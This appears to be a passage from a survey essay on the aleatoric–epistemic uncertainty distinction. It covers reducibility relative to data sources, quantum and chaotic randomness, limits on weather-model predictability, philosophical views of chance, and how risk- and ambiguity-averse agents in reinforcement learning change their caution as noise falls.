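Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Eyke Hüllermeier defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on a stated learning setup, which specifies whether the data, features or model class may change. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. Sale and colleagues regard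 the alleged failures of the distinction as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

This answers some criticisms well. For example, the extra error from fitting a straight line to a curve is aleatoric when only the amount of data can change, and epistemic when the model class can change too. The two classifications conflict only if the description omits what can change.

Another criticism is that the entropy formula can assign less epistemic uncertainty to a learner who seems more ignorant. A learner who considers every bias of a coin equally likely seems as ignorant about the coin as possible, but the formula assigns it only 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty. It assigns a full bit to a learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Lisa Wimmer and colleagues, including Sale and Hüllermeier, raised objections of this kind in 2023. The formula measures how much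 learning the bias would help to predict the next toss, and it would help more with the two-headed or two-tailed coin. Someone who wants to measure ignorance about the bias itself needs a different formula, but can still distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A drawback of this defence is that "this uncertainty is aleatoric" becomes an incomplete statement. Alamri and colleagues accept that the terms are meaningful once the setup is precise, but point out that researchers often leave it unstated. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly observes that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Someone who reads only that a system's remaining error is aleatoric can't tell whether a better sensor or a larger model would help.

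### Uncertainty that only different data can remove

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard formula and the textbook definition can contradict each other. The proof uses a problem with two regions, like a panel with two buttons. The left button lights a lamp red or green at random. The right button always gives the same colour, which the maker chose by tossing a coin. A learner with records of only left presses must predict the colour for the right button.

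The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the right button. Knowing the maker's choice would remove all of it, so the formula gives 0 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. A single press of the right button would also remove it, but a million more left presses would not reduce it. If epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data removes, and that data consists only of left presses, this bit must be aleatoric, which contradicts the formula.

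Young's solution is to state the acquisition class, meaning the ways the learner can collect more data. This divides uncertainty into three parts. The table shows them for a noisier panel, whose right button gives the maker's colour only 90% of the time.

| Part | What removes it | Amount (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the learner knows the maker's choice | 0.469 |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the usual source | 0 |
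| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | 0.531 |

On this panel, the epistemic part stays at 0.531 bits after any number of left presses, but falls to an average of 0.211 bits after one right press and 0.060 after three. Similarly, seismologists may learn little about one site's peculiarities from more recordings elsewhere in the region, but can measure them with an instrument at the site.

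Young shows that rare right presses cause much the same difficulty as a total absence of them. If the right button were noiseless again and accounted for one press in a thousand, the learner would still have 0.90 bits of uncertainty on average after 100 presses, because it would probably not have seen a right press yet. After 10,000 presses, almost no uncertainty would remain.

More data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports whether they differ. Before the report, knowing J wouldn't help predict Y, so the formula counts all the uncertainty about Y as aleatoric. After the report, knowing J would reveal Y, so the formula counts the same uncertainty as epistemic, although the learner still can't predict Y any better.

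These results also matter for ensembles, whose disagreement is often used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic part stayed at 0.531 bits. With enough training, every network learns to give even odds, which is the best available prediction. By this measure, nearly all the uncertainty is then due to chance, although a few observations from the other region would remove about half of it.

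One reply is that few researchers take the textbook definition so literally, and that most may mean only that some data could reduce epistemic uncertainty in principle. Young responds that this already makes reducibility relative to an acquisition class, and that working systems often assume the literal version. For example, some systems collect more data from the same source when epistemic uncertainty is high, and researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Young's theorem therefore counts against those practices more than against Sale and colleagues, who could include the acquisition class in their learning setup.

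Three categories may not be enough either. If the right button were broken, no available data would reveal the maker's choice, so the uncertainty would be epistemic but neither sample-reducible nor mechanism-reducible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) proposes a different third category, for uncertainty about whether an analysis uses the right variables and models. A learner that has never considered a hidden setting can't assign it a probability, so its calculated uncertainty can't include this kind.

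Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, want a separate category for whether an input belongs to the domain a model learned from. They trained five networks on one set of images and tested them on a mix that included images of a different kind. The networks' epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones.

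### A stated resource

Despite their differences, these positions all make reducibility depend on something that the bare words leave out.

| Position | What someone must state | What happens to the two words |
|---|---|---|
| Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen | The model, and what the modeller expects to improve | Keep them as practical labels |
| Bickford Smith and colleagues | The loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data | Replace them |
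| Sale and colleagues | The learning setup and what may change in it | Keep them |
| Young | The acquisition class | Split "epistemic" in two |

These views still differ in more than vocabulary, as a secure pseudorandom generator shows. Once a learner has seen enough output to determine the seed, an ideal reasoner could work out every later bit, so the entropy formula gives zero aleatoric and zero epistemic uncertainty. Young's three parts rest on the same ideal reasoning, so they are also zero. But a real learner that can't find the seed still has a full bit of uncertainty about each new bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty by how the learner actually updates its beliefs, so under their definition this uncertainty exists and more output won't reduce it. For Sale and colleagues, whether it is aleatoric would depend on whether the setup allows the learner more computation.

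Sources also disagree about whether any uncertainty would remain for an agent with every possible resource. The seismic guidance that the National Academies panel reviewed cites the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Morris DeGroot for the view that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Unwin and colleagues treat uncertainty as irreducible in practice rather than in principle, with quantum physics as a possible exception. An engineer can label the inputs to a weld model without settling this question, but it matters more for an agent that keeps gaining instruments, models and computation, because the answer determines whether the agent could eventually remove all noise.

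## Randomness that no predictor may be able to remove

Quantum measurement is the best-known candidate for noise that no improvement in instruments, models or computation could remove. A radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life. In standard quantum theory, nothing about the atom beforehand determines whether it will, so every predictor is left with a full bit of noise.

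Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish two kinds of randomness that physicists call aleatoric. A die roll is random only relative to a model that ignores the die's exact motion. Radioactive decay is random within standard quantum mechanics itself, where "no widening of the hypothesis class recovers determinism". The usual formulas treat both kinds alike, so an entropy figure can't show which one an agent faces.

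Quantum noise doesn't necessarily make large things unpredictable. Of a billion atoms of a radioactive isotope, about half will decay within one half-life, give or take 16,000, which is 0.003% of the expected number. Quantum noise matters to an agent mainly when something amplifies a single event, as a Geiger counter does.

### What Bell tests exclude

Decay might resemble a coin toss, with its outcome determined by a hidden variable that a better instrument would find. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that experiments can test a large class of hidden-variable theories. A later version of his argument takes the form of a game. Two players in separate laboratories each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and answer 0 or 1 without communicating. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

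Suppose hidden variables determine in advance what each player would answer. Let a₀ and a₁ be one player's answers to questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the other's. To win every round, the players need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. But the three equalities imply a₁ = b₁, so the players can meet at most three of the four conditions and win at most 75% of rounds on average. According to quantum theory, players who measure pairs of entangled particles can win up to 85.4%.

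In 2015 a team at Delft University of Technology played this game with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to carry a message between them in time. The team won about 80% of 245 rounds. Players limited to a 75% chance of winning each round would do that well only about 4% of the time, and later experiments have given much stronger evidence that the limit can be beaten.

These results exclude local hidden variables, those with no influence faster than light. The argument also assumes measurement independence, meaning that the hidden variables are statistically unrelated to the questions. If a common cause fixed both, the particles could carry the right answers to exactly the questions that would be asked, and the players could win every round. Experimenters have made such a common cause less plausible by using light from distant quasars to choose the questions, but no experiment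 can rule it out completely.

The win rate also limits how well anyone else could guess a player's answer, even if they know the question. Stefano Pironio and colleagues showed in 2010 that if the win rate is w and S = 8w − 4, the chance of a correct guess is at most ½ + ½√(2 − S²/4).

| Win rate | Best possible guess of one answer |
|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 84% | 69% |
| 85.4% | 50% |

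Pironio's limit applies whatever other information the predictor has gathered, unlike a limit found by repeating a measurement. But it assumes that quantum theory is correct. If one assumes only that nobody can use the devices to signal faster than light, the limit at a win rate of 85.4% rises to 79%, which still leaves some noise for every predictor.

### Deterministic theories that don't help the predictor

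Bell's argument allows deterministic theories with faster-than-light influences. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave function guides its motion. The positions and the wave function together determine the result of every measurement.

An agent that knew the positions exactly could therefore predict the results, but the theory implies that no agent can know them well enough. It assumes that the probability of finding a particle in a given place follows the squared size of its wave function. If this is true at one time, the equations keep it true afterwards. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued in 1992 that the agent's instruments and memory consist of particles that obey the same equations. Recording a particle's position more precisely leaves the particle with a narrower wave function, and the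 probability of where it is within that range follows the squared size of the new function. A narrower wave function spreads out faster, so the agent can predict no better than ordinary quantum theory allows.

In Bohmian mechanics, quantum noise is a lack of knowledge that no agent could remove by learning more, provided that all particles obey the theory's assumption about probabilities. The physicist Antony Valentini has studied what would follow if some particles from the early universe did not obey it. An agent that found such particles could predict measurements more accurately than quantum mechanics allows and send signals faster than light, but nobody has found any.

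The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic too. Every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, but an agent that knows this still can't predict which result it will see.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system the present state determines the future, but small errors in measuring that state grow exponentially. If errors grow at rate r, the forecast remains useful for a time

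T = (1/r) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

If errors double every 1.5 days, their growth rate r is (ln 2)/1.5, or 0.46 per day. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision then extends the forecast by (ln 10)/0.46 days, or about five. Any forecast is possible in principle, but each extra day requires about 1.6 times the precision.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model with this property in 1963. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is much harder to predict, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large motions and spread to the large motions. He proposed that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

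Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the argument with a model that forecasts large weather systems seven days ahead. The model divides the air into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Halving the box size removes some error, but the errors at the next smaller scale might double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. Another halving adds 1.75 days. Even with infinitely small boxes, the forecast would reach only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

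| Number of halvings | Range if each halves the initial error and errors double every 1.5 days | Range if each halves the boxes, as in Palmer's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 8.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 3 | 11.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 22 days | 13.99 days |
| No limit | No limit | 14 days |

The ratio of one half is an illustration, and the real ratio depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is shared among motions of different sizes. In ordinary turbulence, the energy at k waves per unit of distance falls as k^(−5/3). Eddies half as large then turn over in 63% of the time, and a series that starts at seven days adds up to about 19 days. If the energy falls as k^(−3), eddies of every size turn over equally fast, so each halving adds another seven days and the total grows without limit.

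This is the basis of the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz emphasised results with the −5/3 pattern at the scale of large weather systems, where theory and observation favour −3. But Selz and Craig point out in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) that observations show a change to the −5/3 pattern below about 400 kilometres. Motions below that scale could therefore still impose a finite limit on predictability.

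In Palmer's account, the forecast horizon is unlimited only when the initial error is exactly zero. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion have this property. In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the halving argument doesn't apply below that size. Better measurement at those scales would still lengthen the forecast, but a tenfold improvement might add only a few seconds.

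Chaos can also amplify quantum noise. A disturbance 10^30 times smaller than the tolerated error reaches that size after about 100 doublings, or 150 days at 1.5 days per doubling. So even if Lorenz's limit didn't apply and every other error were removed, the weather several months ahead might still be random to an agent.

### Evidence from weather models

Selz and Craig tested for a limit by running a physics-based weather model from initial errors of ten sizes, from 100% down to 0.1% of those in current forecasts. As the errors shrank to about 10%, the forecast range grew as the formula for simple chaos predicts. Below that, the gains shrank and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate. Errors in current forecasts are still large enough that better measurement would extend the range by the full amount the formula predicts.

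Results from a machine-learned model seem to be evidence against such a limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial conditions to fit the forecast to the weather that followed, which reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. In 61 cases where they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, it stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

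The initial conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they reproduce, so the fit isn't simple memorisation. But the method requires data on that weather in advance. The same initial conditions also reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in another network, Pangu-Weather, so some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

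Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found that adjusting only GraphCast's weights improved forecasts about as much as adjusting the initial conditions. Many mixtures of the two corrections worked equally well, so they couldn't tell from a good fit whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. When they accepted a change to the initial conditions only if it improved two networks' forecasts, the gap between the networks' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%.

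The networks may also lack the rapid growth of small errors that would limit real forecasts. When Selz and Craig reduced the initial errors to a thousandth of their usual size in 2023, the errors grew rapidly in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. According to a summary by LMU Munich, Pangu-Weather would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. None of the six machine-learned models in their 2026 study reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if smaller initial errors could extend a forecast indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two of the models disappeared on a different type of processor.

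*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four models that produce a range of possible forecasts also did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. Both studies started every forecast from the same day in June 2021, so they cover little variety in the weather.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that omits small or fast motions. They compared a version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time with one that advances one hour at a time. Errors in the one-hour version grew rapidly, as in a physical model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on every variable at the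 finest time step predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on coarse data.

A coarse model can learn the average effect of small motions without tracking the errors in them, so representing more detail can make an agent's forecasts worse. Vonich and Hakim's results show that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for about a month from a suitable initial state, but not that any measurement taken beforehand could identify that state.

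### A pendulum's unknown state

Deterministic systems don't always amplify errors. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, describe a pendulum with friction, whose angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −0.5ω − sin θ

In a simulation of 1,000 pendulums with slightly different starting states, if all of them begin with gentle swings, they settle towards rest, and uncertainty about their state shrinks without any measurement. If they begin close to the boundary between swinging back and going over the top, some swing back and others go over, so a small initial uncertainty becomes large.

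Uncertainty about the pendulum's starting state can be epistemic or aleatoric. It is epistemic if the pendulum had one definite starting state that someone measured imprecisely, in which case a better sensor could reduce it. If a person releases the pendulum by hand, a little differently each time, Sale and colleagues treat the starting state as a random variable and the uncertainty as aleatoric. The same release can fit either description, depending on whether the question is about that release or about releases in general.

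Sale and colleagues call a system unobservable if some of its states can't be told apart, however many observations one makes. For example, an instrument that records only the pendulum's angular velocity can't show how many full turns the pendulum made before recording began, because the equations are the same after every turn. More readings or greater precision wouldn't help, though a turn counter installed earlier would have.

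A state that an agent cannot observe with one set of instruments could therefore usually be observed with another. If no possible instrument could detect a difference between two states, that difference would add no noise to anything the agent could observe.

Random disturbances leave uncertainty even in states that an agent can observe. Suppose a quantity changes every second by a random amount with a variance of 1, and each reading has an error variance of 1. The variance of the agent's best estimate settles at 0.62, and further readings don't lower it. A perfect sensor would reduce that variance to zero, but a prediction one second ahead would still have an error variance of 1.

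### Opponents who randomise

A coin lands the same way whatever anyone predicts, but an opponent may have a reason to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If the player who wants a mismatch chooses heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can win a share of rounds equal to p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This share is smallest when p is one half. A player who really chooses at random with even odds can't do worse than break even on average, however well the opponent understands their character and strategy.

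How much noise remains depends on how well the opponent randomises, and people randomise badly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices. It won about 53% of almost 10,000 rounds against people, and a better predictor would probably have won more. An opponent who uses a pseudorandom generator is safe only from players who can't break it. A quantum device offers stronger protection, as long as nobody can read its output before the move.

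Better prediction can increase the noise an agent faces, because people who keep losing to a good predictor have a reason to use a randomising device instead of relying on their own habits.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Announcing a prediction can make it false. Imagine a program that reads a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and prints the other digit. The program is deterministic, and an observer who has seen the prediction knows what it will print. But no predictor, however capable, can give the program a correct prediction.

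A public forecast can still be accurate if the response to it varies smoothly. Suppose a radio station forecasts that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, and the share that then takes it is 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 90% would put off so many drivers that only 36% took the bridge. A forecast of 56.25% would come true, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast exists under broad conditions if the response is continuous. A forecaster who learns how people respond can therefore remove the error caused by announcing the forecast. No accurate announced forecast exists for the contrary program, because its response jumps from one digit to the other.

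Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar limit. In matching pennies, each player predicts the other's choice, and one tries to match it while the other tries to avoid a match. Their predictions can't both be right, so giving both players more computing power can't make both predictions reliable. Giving more to only one might still help that player.

### Whether a deterministic world can contain chance

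Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world contains real chances between 0 and 1, or only ignorance. David Lewis argued in 1980 that if you know an event has a 30% chance, you should be 30% confident it will happen, whatever else you know about the past. In a deterministic world, the complete past and the laws of nature together imply what will happen, so someone who knew both should be certain. Lewis concluded that chances in such a world could only be 0 or 1.

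Jonathan Schaffer defended this conclusion in his 2007 paper *Deterministic Chance?*. One of his arguments is that an event has a chance above zero only if it could happen given the actual history and laws. In a deterministic world only one outcome meets this condition, so Schaffer regards the probabilities that scientists assign there as measures of ignorance.

Barry Loewer's *Determinism and Chance* (2001) defends objective chances in a deterministic world by using Lewis's own account of laws, on which the laws of nature belong to the summary of the world that best combines simplicity with information. Deterministic equations of motion alone don't imply that an ice cube will melt in warm water, because a few extremely unusual arrangements of the molecules would prevent it. If the summary also includes a probability distribution over the possible initial states of the universe, it implies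 that melting is overwhelmingly likely. The distribution adds a lot of information and little complexity, so Loewer counts the resulting probabilities as objective. He also argues that ignorance can't explain why ice melts, since it would melt whether or not anyone knew the positions of its molecules.

Loewer's opponents can reply that his chances guide belief only for someone who doesn't know the exact initial state, which makes them look like measures of ignorance again. His defenders can answer that real agents never know that state, and that physics relies heavily on these probabilities whatever we call them.

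The statistician de Finetti traced all uncertainty to a lack of knowledge and rejected objective probability. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) quotes his view that an outcome is uncertain to us in the same way whether we don't know the laws, no such laws exist, we can't do the calculation or we can't obtain precise data. Fowlie adds that de Finetti's approach still allows for stable frequencies. If repeated runs of a process are interchangeable and all we know is that 30% of them produce a 1, our probability for a 1 on the next run should be 30%.

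Whether a chance is objective doesn't determine whether an agent can remove the noise. On Loewer's view, a roulette wheel has objective chances, yet a gambler with a camera can predict its results better than by using those chances alone. In Bohmian mechanics, the outcomes of a quantum measurement have only chances of 0 or 1 on Schaffer's view, yet no agent can predict them better than ordinary quantum theory allows.

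## How noise makes an agent cautious, and what changes when the noise falls

An agent that observes, represents or computes more may face less noise, unless no predictor can remove that noise. Its behaviour can then change even if its goals and its attitude to risk don't. A risk-averse agent penalises options with uncertain outcomes, and less noise makes this penalty smaller. Less noise also helps the agent learn faster, so it sooner loses any caution that comes from ignorance. An agent that starts to suspect a pattern in what it had treated as chance may also respond differently to the same uncertainty, even before it has learned what the pattern is.

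### A penalty for variance

Economists often model risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as outcomes improve. An agent with constant risk aversion a assigns an outcome w the utility −e^(−aw). If w follows a bell curve, the gamble is worth as much to the agent as a certain outcome of

value = mean − (a/2) × variance

An agent with a = 1 values a gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4 at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the agent refuses it, even though it would gain on average.

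Suppose the agent then obtains a feature that explains three quarters of the variance. The feature gives a separate mean for each gamble and leaves a variance of 1. The agent now accepts any gamble whose mean is above 0.5. If these means follow a bell curve around 1.5, with a variance of 3, it accepts about 72% of the gambles. Those it accepts average 2.31, and those it still refuses would have averaged −0.57.

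| Variance explained | Variance left | Mean needed to accept | Cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 75% | 1 | 0.5 | 72% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 77% |

The agent's risk aversion is 1 in every row, but it accepts about a third of the gambles once it can explain just a tenth of the variance. When no noise is left, it makes the same choices as a risk-neutral agent.

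Less noise can also make an agent refuse a gamble it used to accept. If the mean is 3 instead of 1.5, the value without the feature is 1, and the agent accepts every time. With the feature, it refuses about 7% of cases, because it can now recognise the bad ones. The agent's caution therefore becomes more selective when noise falls, and whether it accepts more often overall depends on how attractive the gambles looked before.

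### Faster learning

Noise also affects caution that comes from ignorance. Suppose an agent doesn't know the average outcome of some option, and its belief about that average has a variance of 1. Each trial shows one outcome, with noise variance σ². After n trials, the variance of the belief is

1 / (1 + n/σ²)

An agent needs 36 trials to bring the variance of its belief down to 0.1 when the noise variance is 4, but only 9 when the noise variance is 1. After 9 trials at the higher noise, the variance of its belief would still be 0.31. The number of trials needed is proportional to the noise variance, so any caution that depends on this belief fades four times as fast at the lower noise.

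*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent whose caution depends only on its ignorance. Several networks learn to estimate the value of each action from recorded data, and the agent uses their disagreement to build a set of plausible values to guard against. Noise doesn't appear in this calculation, but noisier data would usually make the networks disagree more and for longer.

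The figure of nine trials assumes that the agent already knows how to use whatever lowered the noise. This matters because a new feature can at first increase the agent's ignorance.

### Suspected structure

Many people are more reluctant to bet when they don't know the odds than when they do. Economists call this additional reluctance ambiguity aversion. Maccheroni and Marinacci (2013), in *Alpha as ambiguity*, a paper they wrote with Doriana Ruffino, derive an approximate formula for an agent that dislikes both risk and ambiguity:

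value = mean − (λ/2) × total variance − (θ/2) × variance of the means across models

Here λ measures risk aversion and θ measures ambiguity aversion. The models are the rules the agent considers possible, and each predicts its own mean. The formula is exact if outcomes and means are normally distributed and both kinds of aversion are constant. Hara and Honda (2016) study investment under these assumptions in *Mutual Fund Theorem for Ambiguity-Averse Investors*.

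Let λ = 1 and θ = 2, and take the same gamble as before. At first the agent has a single model and attributes the whole variance of 4 to chance, so the penalty is 2. Then it suspects that most of this variance is structure it hasn't learned, and considers many models, each with a noise variance of 1, whose means have a variance of 3. The total variance is still 4 and the agent's forecast is the same, but the penalty rises to 2 + 3 = 5. Once the agent learns which model is right, only the noise variance of 1 remains, and the penalty falls to 0.5.

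| What the agent believes | Total variance | Variance of the means | Penalty | Best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is all chance | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Most of it is unlearned structure | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.15 |
| The same, after one informative trial | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| It has learned the structure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column is for an agent that can choose its stake. Doubling the stake doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, so the best stake is the mean divided by twice the penalty (the mean is 1.5 throughout the table). Maccheroni and Marinacci similarly find that greater ambiguity aversion reduces an investor's best exposure to an ambiguous asset. *A Robust Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Ruffino, 2014) extends the formula to a whole market.

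Caution can therefore rise before it falls. The rise may be brief, since in this example one trial that reveals the mean with a noise variance of 1 brings the penalty below its original level. More complicated structure would take longer to learn, and an agent that suspects structure but can't learn it would keep a penalty of 5. Caution may also not rise at all if a network trains on a new input and becomes more accurate without ever representing its own ignorance, in which case the penalty would go straight from 2 to 0.5.

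An agent that suspects structure in the noise may also do better to investigate than to refuse the gamble, just as a bettor can test an unknown coin before calling it. The agent in the example always refused the gamble, but if it investigated first, it could accept most of the time.

### Tail risk in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward that an agent collects from some point onwards. Standard methods maximise its average. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) summarises the main alternatives for agents that should avoid risk. Some use exponential utility, the function behind the variance penalty above. Researchers had applied exponential utility to sequences of decisions by 1972. Others use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from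 the worst.

For a bell curve, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes (the CVaR) is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. The gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so its CVaR is −2.0. A feature that explains three quarters of the variance halves the standard deviation, which reduces the amount subtracted from the mean from 3.5 to 1.8. An agent that accepted only cases with a CVaR above zero would then accept about 44% of them. The same feature cuts the variance penalty by three quarters, so how quickly an agent becomes less cautious as noise falls depends on its risk measure.

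CVaR can also change which probabilities a predictor should report. In an example by Löhr and colleagues, the true chances of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, and the predictor loses points only for surprise above half a nat. Its best report is 61% and 39%. The predictor loses no points by lowering the first figure to 61%, because the surprise stays within the limit, and by raising the second it loses fewer points if the unlikely outcome occurs. If the predictor could tell in advance which outcome would occur, this hedge would not help.

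To calculate CVaR, an agent needs to estimate the whole distribution of returns, not only the average. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trains one network to estimate this distribution and another to choose actions with a good CVaR. The second network learns a range of policies, from extremely cautious to indifferent to risk. According to the paper, one cause of randomness is that an agent can't observe the full state. An agent with a better view of the state could therefore learn a narrower distribution, and it would have less to guard against at the same CVaR setting.

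Seven years later, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies CVaR to learned return distributions for autonomous driving. The random outcomes it guards against come from the unpredictable behaviour of other road users. This noise depends on the predictor, since a car that predicted other drivers better would face less of it.

### Separate penalties for noise and ignorance

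A learned return distribution can be wide because outcomes vary or because the network has seen too little data. In 2017 Depeweg and colleagues gave the two sources separate weights. At each step, their method adds the following to the expected cost:

√(β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance)

Setting β = γ treats all uncertainty alike. On a simulated industrial system, they found the best trade-off between cost and the model's error with γ = 0, so penalising noise only made the results worse. On a wind turbine simulator, a strong noise penalty (γ = 7.5) worked best, which they attribute to the effect of turbulence on cost. Their network represents part of the noise as an extra random input standing for "unobserved stochastic features". If the designers could measure one of those features, its variance would drop out of the term that γ multiplies.

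The agent in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) avoids noise by subtracting a multiple λ of the aleatoric standard deviation from an action's value. By contrast, it uses epistemic variance to encourage exploration, adding random variation to the estimated values of actions it knows little about.

Clements and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training two networks to predict quantiles of the return, such as the level that 10% of returns fall below. They count disagreement between the networks as epistemic uncertainty and the spread that both networks predict as aleatoric. They tested this on a small grid with a cliff, where gusts of wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off the ledge. The path along the ledge had an average return of 4.8, and a safe detour always returned 4. With λ = 0.5, the detour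 is the better choice if the standard deviation of the ledge path's return exceeds 1.6, and the risk-averse agents learned to take it. An agent that measured noise by the spread of a single network's quantiles took longer to find the detour and fell more often during training, because that spread also included epistemic uncertainty.

The treatment of ignorance determines what happens when an agent first suspects structure. Here are the penalties that several rules would give the gamble with an initial variance of 4:

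| Rule | All chance | Structure suspected | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, a = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguity formula, λ = 1, θ = 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Depeweg and colleagues, γ = 1, β = 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Clements and colleagues, λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty ends up smaller under every rule, but caution rises before it falls only under rules that penalise ignorance more heavily than noise. Under the rule of Clements and colleagues, the agent becomes less cautious as soon as it suspects structure in the noise, and it also becomes more willing to explore.

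Later methods vary these choices. *SENTINEL* (2021) applies one risk measure to each kind of uncertainty and combines the two. According to the paper, epistemic risk vanishes as the agent learns about its environment. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from the variance of the ensemble's average distribution. The 2026 driving framework uses both kinds of uncertainty to adjust a safety term in its controller.

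The method of Löhr and colleagues has one setting for how much weight the worst outcomes get and another for how many probabilities count as plausible. In their driving task, a crash probability counts as plausible if it makes the recorded outcomes at least a set fraction as likely as the best estimate does. If that fraction were 5%, the highest plausible probability for a hazard with no recorded crashes would be 26% after 10 observations and 3% after 100.

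### Estimates that don't follow the real noise

These calculations assume that an agent's estimate of noise follows the real noise. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this assumption on agents that learn return distributions in simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states where the learned distributions implied a risk trade-off between the agent's two best actions, then restarted the game from those states 2,000 times for each action. Across three algorithms and three games, the real returns contradicted 40–95% of the strongest implied trade-offs. In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and every continuation gave the same return, yet its learned distributions were wide.

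The agents could learn real risks in a simpler setting, a corridor game with gambles of known size. There, Prasad's method confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and choosing by the learned CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. In the Atari-style games, the same kind of choice was unreliable. At the states that one algorithm marked as riskiest, it picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for a rule that ignored risk. In Seaquest, it picked the safer action only 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the rule that ignored risk.

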